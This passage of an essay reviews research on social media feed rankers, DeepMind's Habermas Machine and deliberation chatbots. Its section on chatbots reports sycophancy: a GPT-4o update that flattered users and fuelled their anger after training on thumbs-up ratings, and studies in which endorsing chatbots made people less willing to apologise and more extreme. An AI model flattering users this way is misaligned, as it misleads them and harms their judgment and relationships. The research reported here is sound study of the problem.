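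The claim is better supported for the two rankers that significantly reduced polarization. Neither detectably changed the total time people spent on the three platforms, but for both, the margin of error includes a loss of about 4%, which a company would consider serious. The total also combines platforms owned by different companies. With Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, people spent about 7% less time on Facebook and 16% more on X. Meta, which owns Facebook, would lose users' time and wouldn't benefit from the gain on X. Stray and colleagues say they don't know why the platforms differed. X's own ranker may have been further from the order that would keep people longest, or some of the time may have moved from Facebook to X.

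Diverse Approval reduced engagement the most. Its users spent 17% less time on X and about 4% less on the three platforms together, and liked, shared and commented less. If the result is typical, platforms would lose more engagement from strict bridging than from demoting hostile posts. But Diverse Approval drew its replacement posts from the same pool for every user, which may explain the loss better than the requirement that posts appeal to both parties. A platform could choose posts that appeal to both parties and also interest the individual user.

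People's reports of their own experiences worsened slightly, by 0.038 standard deviations on average. The survey asked whether they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a negative experience or seen content that was bad for the world. This result would remain significant under the strict correction for ten outcomes, so it has the strongest statistical support of the survey findings. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the decline. Both added posts from accounts that participants did not follow, and Challenging Stereotypes also removed posts. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* adds that the organizers had no chance to refine the rankers with users first, and that more news about the other party may just be unpleasant.

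Challenging Stereotypes shows that engagement can be a poor measure of what people value. Its users took about 11% more actions, such as likes and shares, but reported worse experiences. A company that looked only at its usual engagement measures would have judged the change a success.

Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month trial of a ranker that demotes toxic posts and extremely frequent posters, and promotes constructive dialogue. The researchers compared it with a chronological feed and with one that imitated the major platforms' engagement ranking. They found that the ranker reduced exposure to toxic content and that people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

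### Hiding toxic posts altogether

A simpler approach than reordering posts is to remove the rude or abusive ones. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues tested this on 742 people who used Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, an extension hid any text that a classifier predicted at least three in ten readers would call toxic. It hid about 7% of the posts, comments and replies that would have appeared.

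Engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations overall. People spent 9% less time on Facebook, and they saw 27% fewer advertisements there and 6% fewer on Twitter. They spent some of the time they saved on other sites, including Reddit. If only one platform cleans up its feed, it may therefore lose users' attention to its competitors.

The researchers then ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people, which suggested that readers can be drawn to posts they would rather not see. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. There was also some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, although profanity without hatred didn't bother them.

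A later trial by some of the same researchers found that hiding toxic posts worsened users' mental health, a much less expected drawback. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, followed 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit and used a similar threshold for hiding posts. After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations higher among users who had toxic posts hidden from their feeds. The share with at least moderate symptoms of either rose by 12 percentage points, and loneliness increased by 0.34 standard deviations.

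Another group lost a similar number of posts at random and showed no such effect, so the disruption itself doesn't seem to be the reason. The researchers think toxic posts carry social information. Hiding a friend's angry outburst also hides what the friend cares about. In line with this, the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary acquaintances, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussions are organized by topic. Among the hidden toxic political posts whose party the researchers could identify, most came from the user's own side.

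The loneliness result needs particular caution. The researchers added those questions only after the first of the trial's two waves had finished its main survey, so fewer people answered them. Fewer than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled were included in the analysis, though the researchers found no sign that hiding posts affected who dropped out. Another trial should replicate the findings before anyone concludes that seeing toxic posts is good for people.

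The findings seem to conflict with the trial on X, where people who saw fewer hostile posts felt less angry and sad. But those participants described how they felt at that moment, while the mental-health questionnaires covered the previous two weeks. The posts also differed, since a political post can be hostile without being rude, and much rudeness has nothing to do with politics. Stray and colleagues found no change in well-being when they demoted toxic posts without hiding them, although they used a different questionnaire. Demotion may be less disruptive than removal because people can still find a friend's post if they look for it.

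Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest covering toxic posts with a warning that users can click through, or treating friends' posts more leniently than those of influencers and institutions. Both would suit deliberation better than removing them all, because some serious objections are rude and people can't weigh objections they never see.

### Small effects that might last

Reranking has modest effects compared with other ways of reducing polarization. According to Stray and colleagues, Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood reviewed such attempts in *Why Depolarization Is Hard* (2025) and found an average shift of 5.4 points on the 100-point thermometer. Most of the attempts were one-off encounters, such as watching a video or having a conversation, and the reviewers doubted that the effects would last or that anyone could deliver the encounters to millions of people. Reranking avoids the problem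 of scale because a company can change every user's feed at once.

It is less clear whether reranking avoids the first problem. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's organizers call the effects of an algorithmic change permanent and potentially compounding, but the trial didn't show either. The researchers measured attitudes while people were still using the altered feeds, so they don't know what would happen after a ranker was switched off, or whether people would get used to it after a few years. Unlike a weekend in Dallas, a feed is part of daily life, so there is good reason to expect its effects to last longer, but a longer trial is needed to test that.

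The organizers expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranker for everyone, partly because their trial couldn't rerank feeds on phones, which account for most social media use. More exposure would probably help, but the trial on X suggests that it wouldn't make the effect several times larger. Participants in that trial spent an average of 44 minutes a day in the browser, about five times as long as those in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and warmed towards the other party by only about two degrees. The comparison is rough because the X trial changed feeds for just a week.

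Another argument is that if one user becomes less hostile and shares less hostile material, her friends' feeds improve as well. The first toxicity trial gives this some direct support. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that people who saw less toxic content wrote posts and comments that were 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. A trial that alters isolated users' feeds does not measure how that change affects other users.

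The organizers' last argument is that professional authors may write more constructively if the ranker rewards it. This is plausible, but a campaign could also score well with the classifiers by presenting a misleading claim through a touching personal story in a respectful tone. The posts in both trials were written for the platforms' existing rankers, so their authors had no reason to try this.

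The argument for larger effects is therefore based on good evidence about ordinary users but mostly on guesswork about professionals. It also doesn't account for the slightly worse experiences that participants reported. Across a whole platform, even a slightly worse experience might lead some people to leave or switch feeds, and those who most enjoy political fights could be the first to do so.

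Some of the organizers are now building GreenEarth, a set of open-source tools for feeds on Bluesky, a social network where users can choose among rankers made by others. It should show whether anyone wants such a feed when they know what it does. It will be less informative about using one as the default for everyone, because people who choose it may already be tired of the fighting.

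## The Habermas Machine: AI that drafts shared statements

A ranker can only choose among posts that people have already written, and nobody may have written one that both sides could accept. A language model could write it. Google DeepMind built a system to do this, called the Habermas Machine, and Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments involving 5,734 UK residents. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who by their account held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The system is optimized to write the paragraph that a small group of people who disagree will endorse most strongly.

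### From five opinions to one statement

The machine copies caucus mediation, in which a mediator meets each party privately and then proposes something all of them might accept. In a typical session, about five people spent an hour on three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person had five minutes to write a private opinion. The opinions averaged 65 words and usually included reasons.

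Two language models then process the opinions. The larger one reads all of them and drafts 16 candidate statements. The smaller one is a reward model that makes predictions for each member of the group rather than for raters in general. It takes one member's opinion and one candidate, and outputs a score for how much that member would agree with the candidate. Sorting the candidates by score gives the member's predicted ranking. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats this simulated election to produce several winning statements.

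The members, who never speak or write to one another, then rank the statements themselves, and the same voting rule selects one. Each member writes a private critique of it, the machine uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the members rank those. Finally, they say whether they prefer the original winner or the revised one.

DeepMind trained both models on earlier rounds of the same exercise with 2,473 people. The larger model learned from statements that participants had rated highly, and the reward model learned from their rankings. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), an essay by several of the developers, the simulated election did the most to raise people's endorsement of the final statements.

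### What the voting rule can and can't do

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time by counting how many voters rank one above the other. A candidate that beats every other candidate wins. Suppose the machine has drafted three statements for a group discussing the shopkeeper's street. Statement A would close the street to cars, B would close it only during school hours, and C would leave it open.

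| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | Two: A, B, C. One: B, A, C. Two: C, B, A | Three: A, B, C. Two: C, B, A |
| A against B | B wins 3–2 | A wins 3–2 |
| A against C | A wins 3–2 | A wins 3–2 |
| B against C | B wins 3–2 | B wins 3–2 |
| Winner | B | A |

In Group 1, the compromise wins even though only one member ranks it first and a simple count of first places would have put it last. In Group 2, A wins because a majority ranks it first, even though two of the five members rank it last and nobody ranks B last. The Schulze method always selects a statement that more than half of the group ranks first, so the voting rule alone does not guarantee bridging.

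A different rule, choosing the statement whose worst placing was highest, would pick B in both groups, much as the bridging formula for feeds favours the post with the higher minimum approval. Experiments with a 2022 predecessor of the machine used rules ranging from weighting everyone equally to considering only the most dissatisfied member. Protecting that member can let one person overrule everyone else. If 99 people ranked the statements A, B, C and one ranked them C, B, A, the worst-placing rule would still pick B, even though 99 people preferred A.

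Sometimes no statement beats all the others. Among nine people, statement 1 might beat statement 2 by 7 to 2, statement 2 might beat statement 3 by 6 to 3, and statement 3 might beat statement 1 by 5 to 4. In a cycle like this, the Schulze method in effect ignores the narrowest win, so statement 1 wins. The method also stops near-copies from splitting the vote, which matters when one model drafts all the candidates. If three of the five members want to close the street and the machine words that position in three ways, each of them might rank a different wording first. A statement that the other two members both rank first would then win a count of first places, even though most of the group disagrees with it.

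The outcome depends on the drafts as much as on the rule. If the machine never writes B, A beats C in both groups. The developers acknowledge in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* that they prevented exact duplicates but did nothing else to ensure variety among the drafts.

The rankings in the simulated election are also only predictions. If the reward model wrongly predicts that the one person in Group 1 who prefers B would rank the statements A, B, C, then Group 1's predicted rankings match Group 2's and A wins. The developers warn that such errors may be more common for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. The real vote is only a partial safeguard, because members vote on statements that have already won a simulated election. They can use their critiques to ask for a missing compromise, but only if they think of it.

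### The machine against human mediators

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly made one person in each the mediator. They trained the mediators to write group statements and offered a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. This is a modest lead over amateurs, so it doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced mediator. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the human statements' 105, and people tended to rate longer statements more highly. But members still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

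Another 155 people, who had not been in the groups, found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less like the opinion of one person. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. In the summary at the front of their paper, the researchers nevertheless list "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages.

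The human mediators had no chance to revise their statements. In other groups, where the machine did revise, members preferred the revised statement to the original in 64% to 68% of cases. Members might have preferred any new statement after putting effort into a critique, so the researchers ran a further test with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine used them for only some of the new statements. Members ranked the statements that used their critiques above those that didn't.

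### Whether groups became less divided

The researchers measured division by asking members before and after the session whether they agreed with a position, such as "Taxes are too high". They then calculated:

group agreement = the difference between the percentage who agree and the percentage who disagree

A group of five split three to two scores 20, a four-to-one split scores 60, and a group entirely on one side scores 100. After using the machine, groups scored about 8 points higher on average. One person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average gain equals one such move in every five discussions. In the first of three sets of groups, the share of groups entirely on one side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

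People said their own view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of discussions and had not changed in 60%. But in two thirds of discussions, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original written opinion. In at least a quarter of discussions, then, people reported no change of mind but still preferred the machine's wording to their own, so some of its success probably comes from writing better than its users do.

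Tessler and colleagues also recruited 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements, and these groups became no less divided. The researchers describe this as evidence that mediation reduces division when a direct exchange of views does not, but the participants exchanged only short paragraphs, with no conversation or critiques. The result suggests that reading a few opposing opinions is not enough to reduce division, but it can't show how the machine compares with a good discussion. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, so the effect may be due more to mediation itself than to AI.

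Opinions moved more often towards the majority than away from it. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. This resembles the group polarization that Sunstein described. Group members never met, which should have reduced the pressure to conform, but they may still have felt some when reading a text presented as the group's opinion.

The statements themselves gave the minority more weight. To measure this, the researchers converted each text into a long list of numbers and used it to place the text on a line running from "no" to "yes". They then estimated the minority's weight, w:

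position of statement = w × position of minority + (1 − w) × position of majority

Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the critiques gave them more influence than their numbers alone would have. If the majority's position were +1 and the minority's −1, the statement would move from 0.42 to 0.28, still on the majority's side. The calculation covers only how far a statement leans towards yes or no, so a statement could lean by the right amount and still leave out the minority's best reason.

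### A more representative sample

Most participants came from an online crowdsourcing platform. To check the results on a broader public, the researchers recruited 200 people through the Sortition Foundation, which organizes citizens' assemblies. The sample matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. Participants met online for an hour a week over three weeks in spring 2023. Groups again became less divided, and members again endorsed the statements.

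All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them, separate groups moved in the same direction.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

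The statistical evidence is strong only for the first two rows. Opinions on Brexit did not move at all.

Separate groups might converge because the same reasons persuade most people, or because the machine slants every group's statement the same way. The researchers looked for a slant by testing whether groups whose statements leaned further towards "agree" also moved further in that direction. They found a slight tendency that chance could explain, and concluded that AI bias was not responsible for the shifts. A sample of 200 people is too small to support so firm a conclusion. Every group used the machine, so nobody knows where a human mediator would have led them. Unlike a Deliberative Poll, the assembly had no briefing materials or experts. The machine doesn't check facts either, so if the members share a mistaken belief, it may well put that belief in their statement.

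### Trust in a machine that seems neutral

In May 2025 *Science* published a letter by the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg about the study. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that participants may have trusted the machine because it seemed objective, and that this trust may come from misunderstanding design choices such as the ranking method and the tuning of the models. The street example supports their concern, because a member of Group 2 who sees A win could take it for the group's common ground without knowing that another reasonable rule would have chosen B.

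Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, so they weren't deceived about the source. But this doesn't resolve Cohen and Kugelberg's concern, because knowing the source could have made the statements seem impartial. It could also have had the opposite effect, since some people dislike the idea of a computer generating political views. Researchers could test this by showing everyone the same statements and telling half the participants that a person wrote them. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, calls for research on this question in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM. If the label changes how strongly people endorse a statement, the 56% preference partly reflects what they think of machines.

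A ready-made consensus could also influence people regardless of who they think wrote it. *Toward building deliberative digital media* warns that simply presenting one may be "leading the witness". The drift towards the majority is consistent with this, but it would also happen if the majority tended to have better arguments.

### Whether agreement is the right goal

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine's designers misread Habermas. In his theory, people who argue must be open to agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to impose their will, but a discussion that ends in disagreement hasn't necessarily failed. The machine, however, always finishes with a group statement, and its designers judge it by how many people endorse that statement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) attributes to Volpe a similar argument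 that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation.

Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a "settled disagreement". *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the designers could also prompt the machine to set out where people disagree. These replies show that the machine can produce an honest account of a conflict, but not that its objective favours one. Such an account wins only if members rank it above vaguer text that sounds like agreement.

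Some of Palomo Hernández's other objections concern the experiments more than the machine. He argues that citizens should control the agenda. In the experiments, a language model generated the questions from 175 that the researchers had written, and the researchers removed any likely to provoke offensive comments. He accepts, though, that citizens could use the same machine to discuss their own questions. He also calls the machine's standard of fairness utilitarian because it adds up everyone's satisfaction. That describes the 2022 predecessor better than the 2024 version, which compares rankings and never adds up how strongly people feel.

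Spang and Coeckelbergh, in *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, object that ignoring strength of feeling overlooks how much more some people have to lose than others. The shopkeeper's livelihood may depend on the street, but her ranking counts no more than that of someone who never goes there. Giving more weight to people with more at stake would require someone to decide who they are, and if participants reported their own stakes, everyone would have a reason to exaggerate.

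### Participants who never meet

Palomo Hernández and Sætra both object that participants never address one another, so nobody has to answer an objection or defend a claim to someone who doubts it. By the definition of deliberation used here, the machine does well at giving people equal chances to be heard. It does badly at having them give reasons that others can examine, because each person's reasons reach the others only through the machine's summary.

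*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) partly defends the format, arguing that writing a critique pushes people to consider underlying reasons and that revising a shared text is an indirect form of collaboration. The developers add that privacy frees people from the pressure to say what others want to hear, but they accept that the format leaves out much of what builds trust and empathy in person. This loss matters much more when two hostile communities have to live with the result than when a committee needs to agree on the wording of a document.

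People can use deliberation software and still talk to each other. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes Deliberative Polls in six middle-income countries, where small groups talked by video on Stanford's automated platform. A group could also discuss the Habermas Machine's draft face to face. Its developers suggest something close to this in their essay, with a human facilitator editing the drafts before the group sees them.

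### Fishkin's trilemma and the promise of scale

The main argument for such a restricted exchange is that it could include far more people. Fishkin describes a trilemma among participation, political equality and deliberation. Large-scale voting gives millions of people an equal say but doesn't require them to think. An open online forum lets many people argue, but organized groups can dominate it. A Deliberative Poll gives its members an equal voice and time to think, but it can include only a few hundred people. The developers hope AI could ease this conflict. The machine writes a statement in seconds, and by 2024 a language model could already process a thousand opinions at once.

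DeepMind tested the Habermas Machine on groups of no more than five. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, the developers warn that seeking the approval of very large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". It would also be hard to check whether a statement reflected a thousand opinions or included some that nobody had expressed. They propose working in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then combine these statements ten at a time until only one remained. Residents could inspect the result at every stage.

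Layers make the process easier to check, but they can distort it. If the machine followed the majority at every stage, a position could win with the support of 216 of the 1,000 residents (six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters). The real machine gives minorities some weight, and seating people at random would make this outcome extremely unlikely. Seating people by neighbourhood would be riskier, because neighbours often share opinions.

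The Habermas Machine is now an old system, since its experiments took place in 2023 with Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. Palomo Hernández noted in 2025 that only the design team had tested the machine. Newer models could probably draft better statements, but that would not settle the objections about trust, agreement or isolation.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) went further by removing people from most of the process. Bakker, a leader of the DeepMind study, also worked on it. On the project's public website, an AI agent interviews its user, stores what it learns and joins debates on the user's behalf. The agents write opinions, draft candidate statements and rank them, and the Schulze method picks the winner. By May 2026, the site had 159 agents, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 debates.

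Participation then takes users almost no time, but the agents may not represent them well. Opinions that agents wrote unprompted had an average similarity to one another of 0.745, where 1 is the maximum. Opinions written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649, although there were only 33 of them. In one debate, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions began with the same phrase. Users can correct their agents, but only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion. The rest may have been satisfied with the opinions or may never have looked at them.

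### What endorsing a statement proves

A statement can win approval by being vague. Low and colleagues checked for this by comparing ten ways of turning the agents' opinions into one statement. For ten debates, two language models judged how well each statement represented the participants and how specific it was about what to do. The table compares the site's method with a single prompt asking a language model for a specific statement. Representation is the share of comparisons in which a statement beat an ordinary AI summary.

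| Method | Representation (GPT / Claude as judge) | Specificity out of 5 (GPT / Claude as judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' drafts, Schulze method | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One request for a specific statement | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

A score of 2 for specificity means that a statement gives a direction but no details, so the site's winning statements were rather vague. The researchers conclude that there is a tradeoff between representing everyone and being specific. The tradeoff is severe when GPT judges the statements and slight when Claude does, and no people judged them. Replacing the Schulze method with another way of combining the same rankings made little difference, but changing the drafting model's instructions made a large difference. At least on this site, what the model drafts seems to matter more than how the rankings are combined.

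The shopkeeper and her opponents might all endorse a statement that the council should make the crossing safer while protecting local businesses. She could endorse it without learning that most of the plan's supporters are parents, or why they expect trade to survive. She might instead endorse it because she learned these things from it and found them reasonable. Her rating would be the same in both cases, so endorsement alone is not evidence of understanding.

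Some evidence suggests that participants in the DeepMind study did more than approve a pleasant text. In surveys, they often said they had learned about other viewpoints, and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt one. Those who endorsed the final statement more strongly also moved further towards the positions others in their group had started with, but people already inclined to agree would probably do both. As Sætra points out in Communications of the ACM, the researchers didn't measure whether participants came to respect their opponents or understand them better.

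The Habermas Machine study could have tested understanding directly by asking each member, before and after the session, to write the strongest case for the other side. People on that side would then say, without knowing who wrote it, whether they accepted it as their own. This would add only a few minutes per question, since members already write private paragraphs for the machine. If opponents accepted more of the cases written after the session than of those written before it, the members would have gained some understanding, even in a group that rejected every statement the machine wrote.

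## Chatbots that agree with users and chatbots that question them

The Habermas Machine writes for a group whose members disagree. Most chatbot conversations involve only one person, so nobody who disagrees is there to object. The user hears objections only if the chatbot raises them, and its training may have rewarded it for leaving them out.

### How approval turns into flattery

Suppose the shopkeeper tells a chatbot that the people who want to close her street are smug cyclists who don't care about local trade. A flattering answer would agree and praise her for standing up to them. A candid one would point out that some of them may be parents worried about the crossing. Suppose also that the company's main reward signal gives the candid answer 0.7 and the flattering one 0.4, and that users would press thumbs-up for the candid answer half the time and for the flattering one 90% of the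 time. The company adds the two signals:

total reward = main score + w × chance of a thumbs-up

The candid answer scores higher when w is 0.5, by 0.95 to 0.85, but the flattering answer scores higher when w is 1, by 1.3 to 1.2. The candid answer still has the higher main score, but that score now counts for less.

Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 24 April it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives in every conversation, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

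The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also suspected that the model's memory of past conversations made the problem worse in some cases. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

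OpenAI's checks before the release didn't catch the problem. The company had no test for sycophancy, and its other automated tests looked good. It also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. These users liked the new model, but the fault came from training on thumbs-up ratings, so a trial that counted those ratings was unlikely to expose it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response.

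### What agreement does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common sycophancy is when people ask for advice. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by a vote of readers. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

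The researchers asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it for eight turns with a chatbot, which endorsed the actions of half of them and criticized those of the other half. On seven-point scales, people whose chatbot endorsed their actions felt 1.04 points more in the right than the others and were 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger among 1,605 other people, who only imagined being in a dispute and read a single answer. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

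The comparison had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite rather than from flattery making them surer of themselves. Cheng and colleagues did try neutral answers, but found that readers often took them as agreement. A chatbot that just helps with the request, without mentioning the other side, may therefore have some of the same effect as one that flatters.

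Participants rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were about 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Telling people that an answer came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not protect them from its influence. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and the effects were stronger among people who thought so.

Agreement seems to affect political opinions as well as personal conflicts. Rathje, Ye and colleagues base the main finding in their title, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, on three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* adds that people enjoyed these chatbots for the validation, and that the researchers warn of AI "echo chambers" whose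 users prefer sycophancy and don't notice it.

Even a careful reasoner can become overconfident when a chatbot agrees with her. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that is likely to say yes whether a user asks if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. Suppose someone is 60% sure that films are getting longer and treats the chatbot as an independent adviser who is right 70% of the time. She should then multiply her odds by 7/3 each time it agrees, which takes her to 78% after one answer and 89% after two. But if the chatbot would have agreed just as readily with the opposite view, its answers give her no evidence, and she should still be 60% sure.

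### Written rules and actual behaviour

OpenAI's Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April update. The rule had little effect because nobody measured whether the model followed it. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold back a model that behaves badly, even if users like the model. Cheng and colleagues tested models of the GPT-4o generation, so their figures can't show whether newer models do better.

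Political neutrality is harder to check, because a chatbot can agree with each user and still push users in one direction on average. A Financial Times analysis, reposted by The Living Library, examined this on questions of policy and society. It found that Grok guided conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek guided them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. All four moved people away from the most extreme positions on both sides and closer to experts' views, even after accounting for sycophancy. None of them was therefore neutral in the sense of having no influence.

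The result seems to conflict with the experiments in which agreement made people more extreme. Those experiments isolated the effect of agreement, whereas an ordinary chatbot mixes agreement with information. The subject may also matter, because a chatbot has only the user's account of a quarrel between friends but has been trained on a great deal of other material about immigration or taxes.

### A chatbot that asks for reasons

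A chatbot can also be built to question its users. In *Beyond argumentation*, Enríquez (2025) tested such a chatbot in two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants on deliberation.io, a platform for research on deliberation. The chatbot uses Socratic dialogue, which means it asks open-ended questions about the user's argument and gives no opinions or answers. If someone wrote that nobody with a mental illness should be allowed to buy a gun, it might ask which illnesses they had in mind, and why those.

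The trial's registration, Braley's *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (2025), describes the alternatives in the first experiment, which was about guns and mental illness:

| Condition | What the participant did | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective writing | Wrote four or five sentences in support of their view, without AI | Thinking about the issue alone |
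| Emotional regulation | Discussed their feelings about the issue with a chatbot | Calming down |
| Grammar correction | Had a chatbot correct their writing but not comment on its content | Using a chatbot at all |
| Waiting | Waited two minutes | The passage of time |

Participants gave their position on a scale from −5 to +5. The researchers planned to rate how thoughtful each argument was, and offered some participants a $1 bonus, or a ticket in a lottery for $10, if their argument ranked in the top quarter.

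Enríquez found that the Socratic chatbot moderated extreme positions significantly more than reflective writing, emotional regulation or grammar correction did. This experiment is more informative about the cause than the other one, because it suggests that the questions had an effect that writing alone did not.

The second experiment compared the Socratic chatbot only with grammar correction, but it covered abortion, handgun regulation and voter identification. People with extreme positions again became more moderate. They also made more donations across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments, so the change extended beyond their self-reported positions. The effect was largest for abortion, the issue on which the parties had initially agreed most.

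A month later the results were mixed, and the conversations had hardly affected opinions on other issues. Similarly, participants in the Dallas weekend had mostly returned to their earlier policy views within a year.

### Perspectives or better arguments

The researchers wanted to learn whether the chatbot could improve people's arguments. After analysing the transcripts, Enríquez concluded that people moderated their views because they considered other perspectives more, not because they argued better. He sees this as a challenge to standard deliberative theory, in which better arguments are supposed to produce this moderation.

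The challenge may be smaller than it sounds. The shopkeeper could learn what parents fear at the crossing, weigh that as a reason and change her mind without writing a better argument of her own. The explanation also fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or that person's perspective.

But the transcripts are weak evidence of cause. People who were already softening their views may have been more willing to write about the other side, and some questions may have prompted them to. Another experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that asks only how others see the issue or one that asks only for stronger support for their own view.

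The chatbot's effect was concentrated among people who started with low confidence in their views, who tend to follow the lead of political elites, and who have little contact with the other party. People who rarely meet opponents have the most to gain from thinking about them, but those who tend to follow authority may have read the questions as a hint that a sensible person would be less extreme. Participants felt as much in control of their opinions as people in the comparison conditions, which is reassuring but doesn't rule this out, because people can misjudge chatbots, as they did when they called the sycophantic ones objective.

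### The platform in Washington

In July 2025, Washington, D.C., became the first US city to use deliberation.io. According to the DC Office of the Chief Technology Officer's *Bowser Administration Announces First-of-Its-Kind AI Pilot Program* (2025), the platform would gather opinions around a public meeting on how the local government should use AI. The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) reports that people can use the platform to consider a topic alone, answer a chatbot's questions and see how others' opinions are distributed. It can also generate follow-up questions for the group.

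More than 100 residents took part in the July session, according to a later presentation by the DC Office of the Chief Technology Officer, *AI Public Listening Session* (2025). Homeowners, renters, parents and students all wanted much the same thing, a single easy way to reach public services. The office concluded that their feedback "validates" a $4.5 million investment in the city's web portals.

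Residents then spent several months considering how much the city should support AI innovation. They could comment anonymously, vote on others' comments and answer follow-up questions. StateScoop's *Washington, D.C.'s civic engagement platform is bringing residents into AI policymaking* reported that the platform did not check whether participants lived in the city, and that the city's chief technology officer welcomed this because he also wanted to hear from commuters.

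The pilot shows that a government can run such a consultation. It provides little evidence on whether the chatbot helps people who disagree, since hardly anyone objects to better websites. The participants were also volunteers, and the city had no comparison group.

### Helping people talk to each other

An earlier approach put the AI between two people who disagreed. In an experiment published in the journal PNAS in 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues had 1,574 people with different views on gun control discuss the issue in an online chat. In some conversations, GPT-3, an early language model, suggested kinder or more appreciative ways to word a message before the participant sent it. Participants accepted about two thirds of the suggestions, according to The Decoder's *Chatbots can improve online political debate, study finds*. The conversations improved, but participants' views on gun policy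 did not change.

That experiment achieved nothing by the standard of moderation, but it did fairly well by the definition of deliberation used here, because the participants faced a real opponent and made up their own minds. The suggestions changed how people spoke, but not which reasons they had to consider. The bot in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) instead followed a group's chat and added arguments that nobody had made. In two experiments it significantly widened the range of arguments, and telling people that it was an AI made no significant difference.

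### Newer chatbots that disagree

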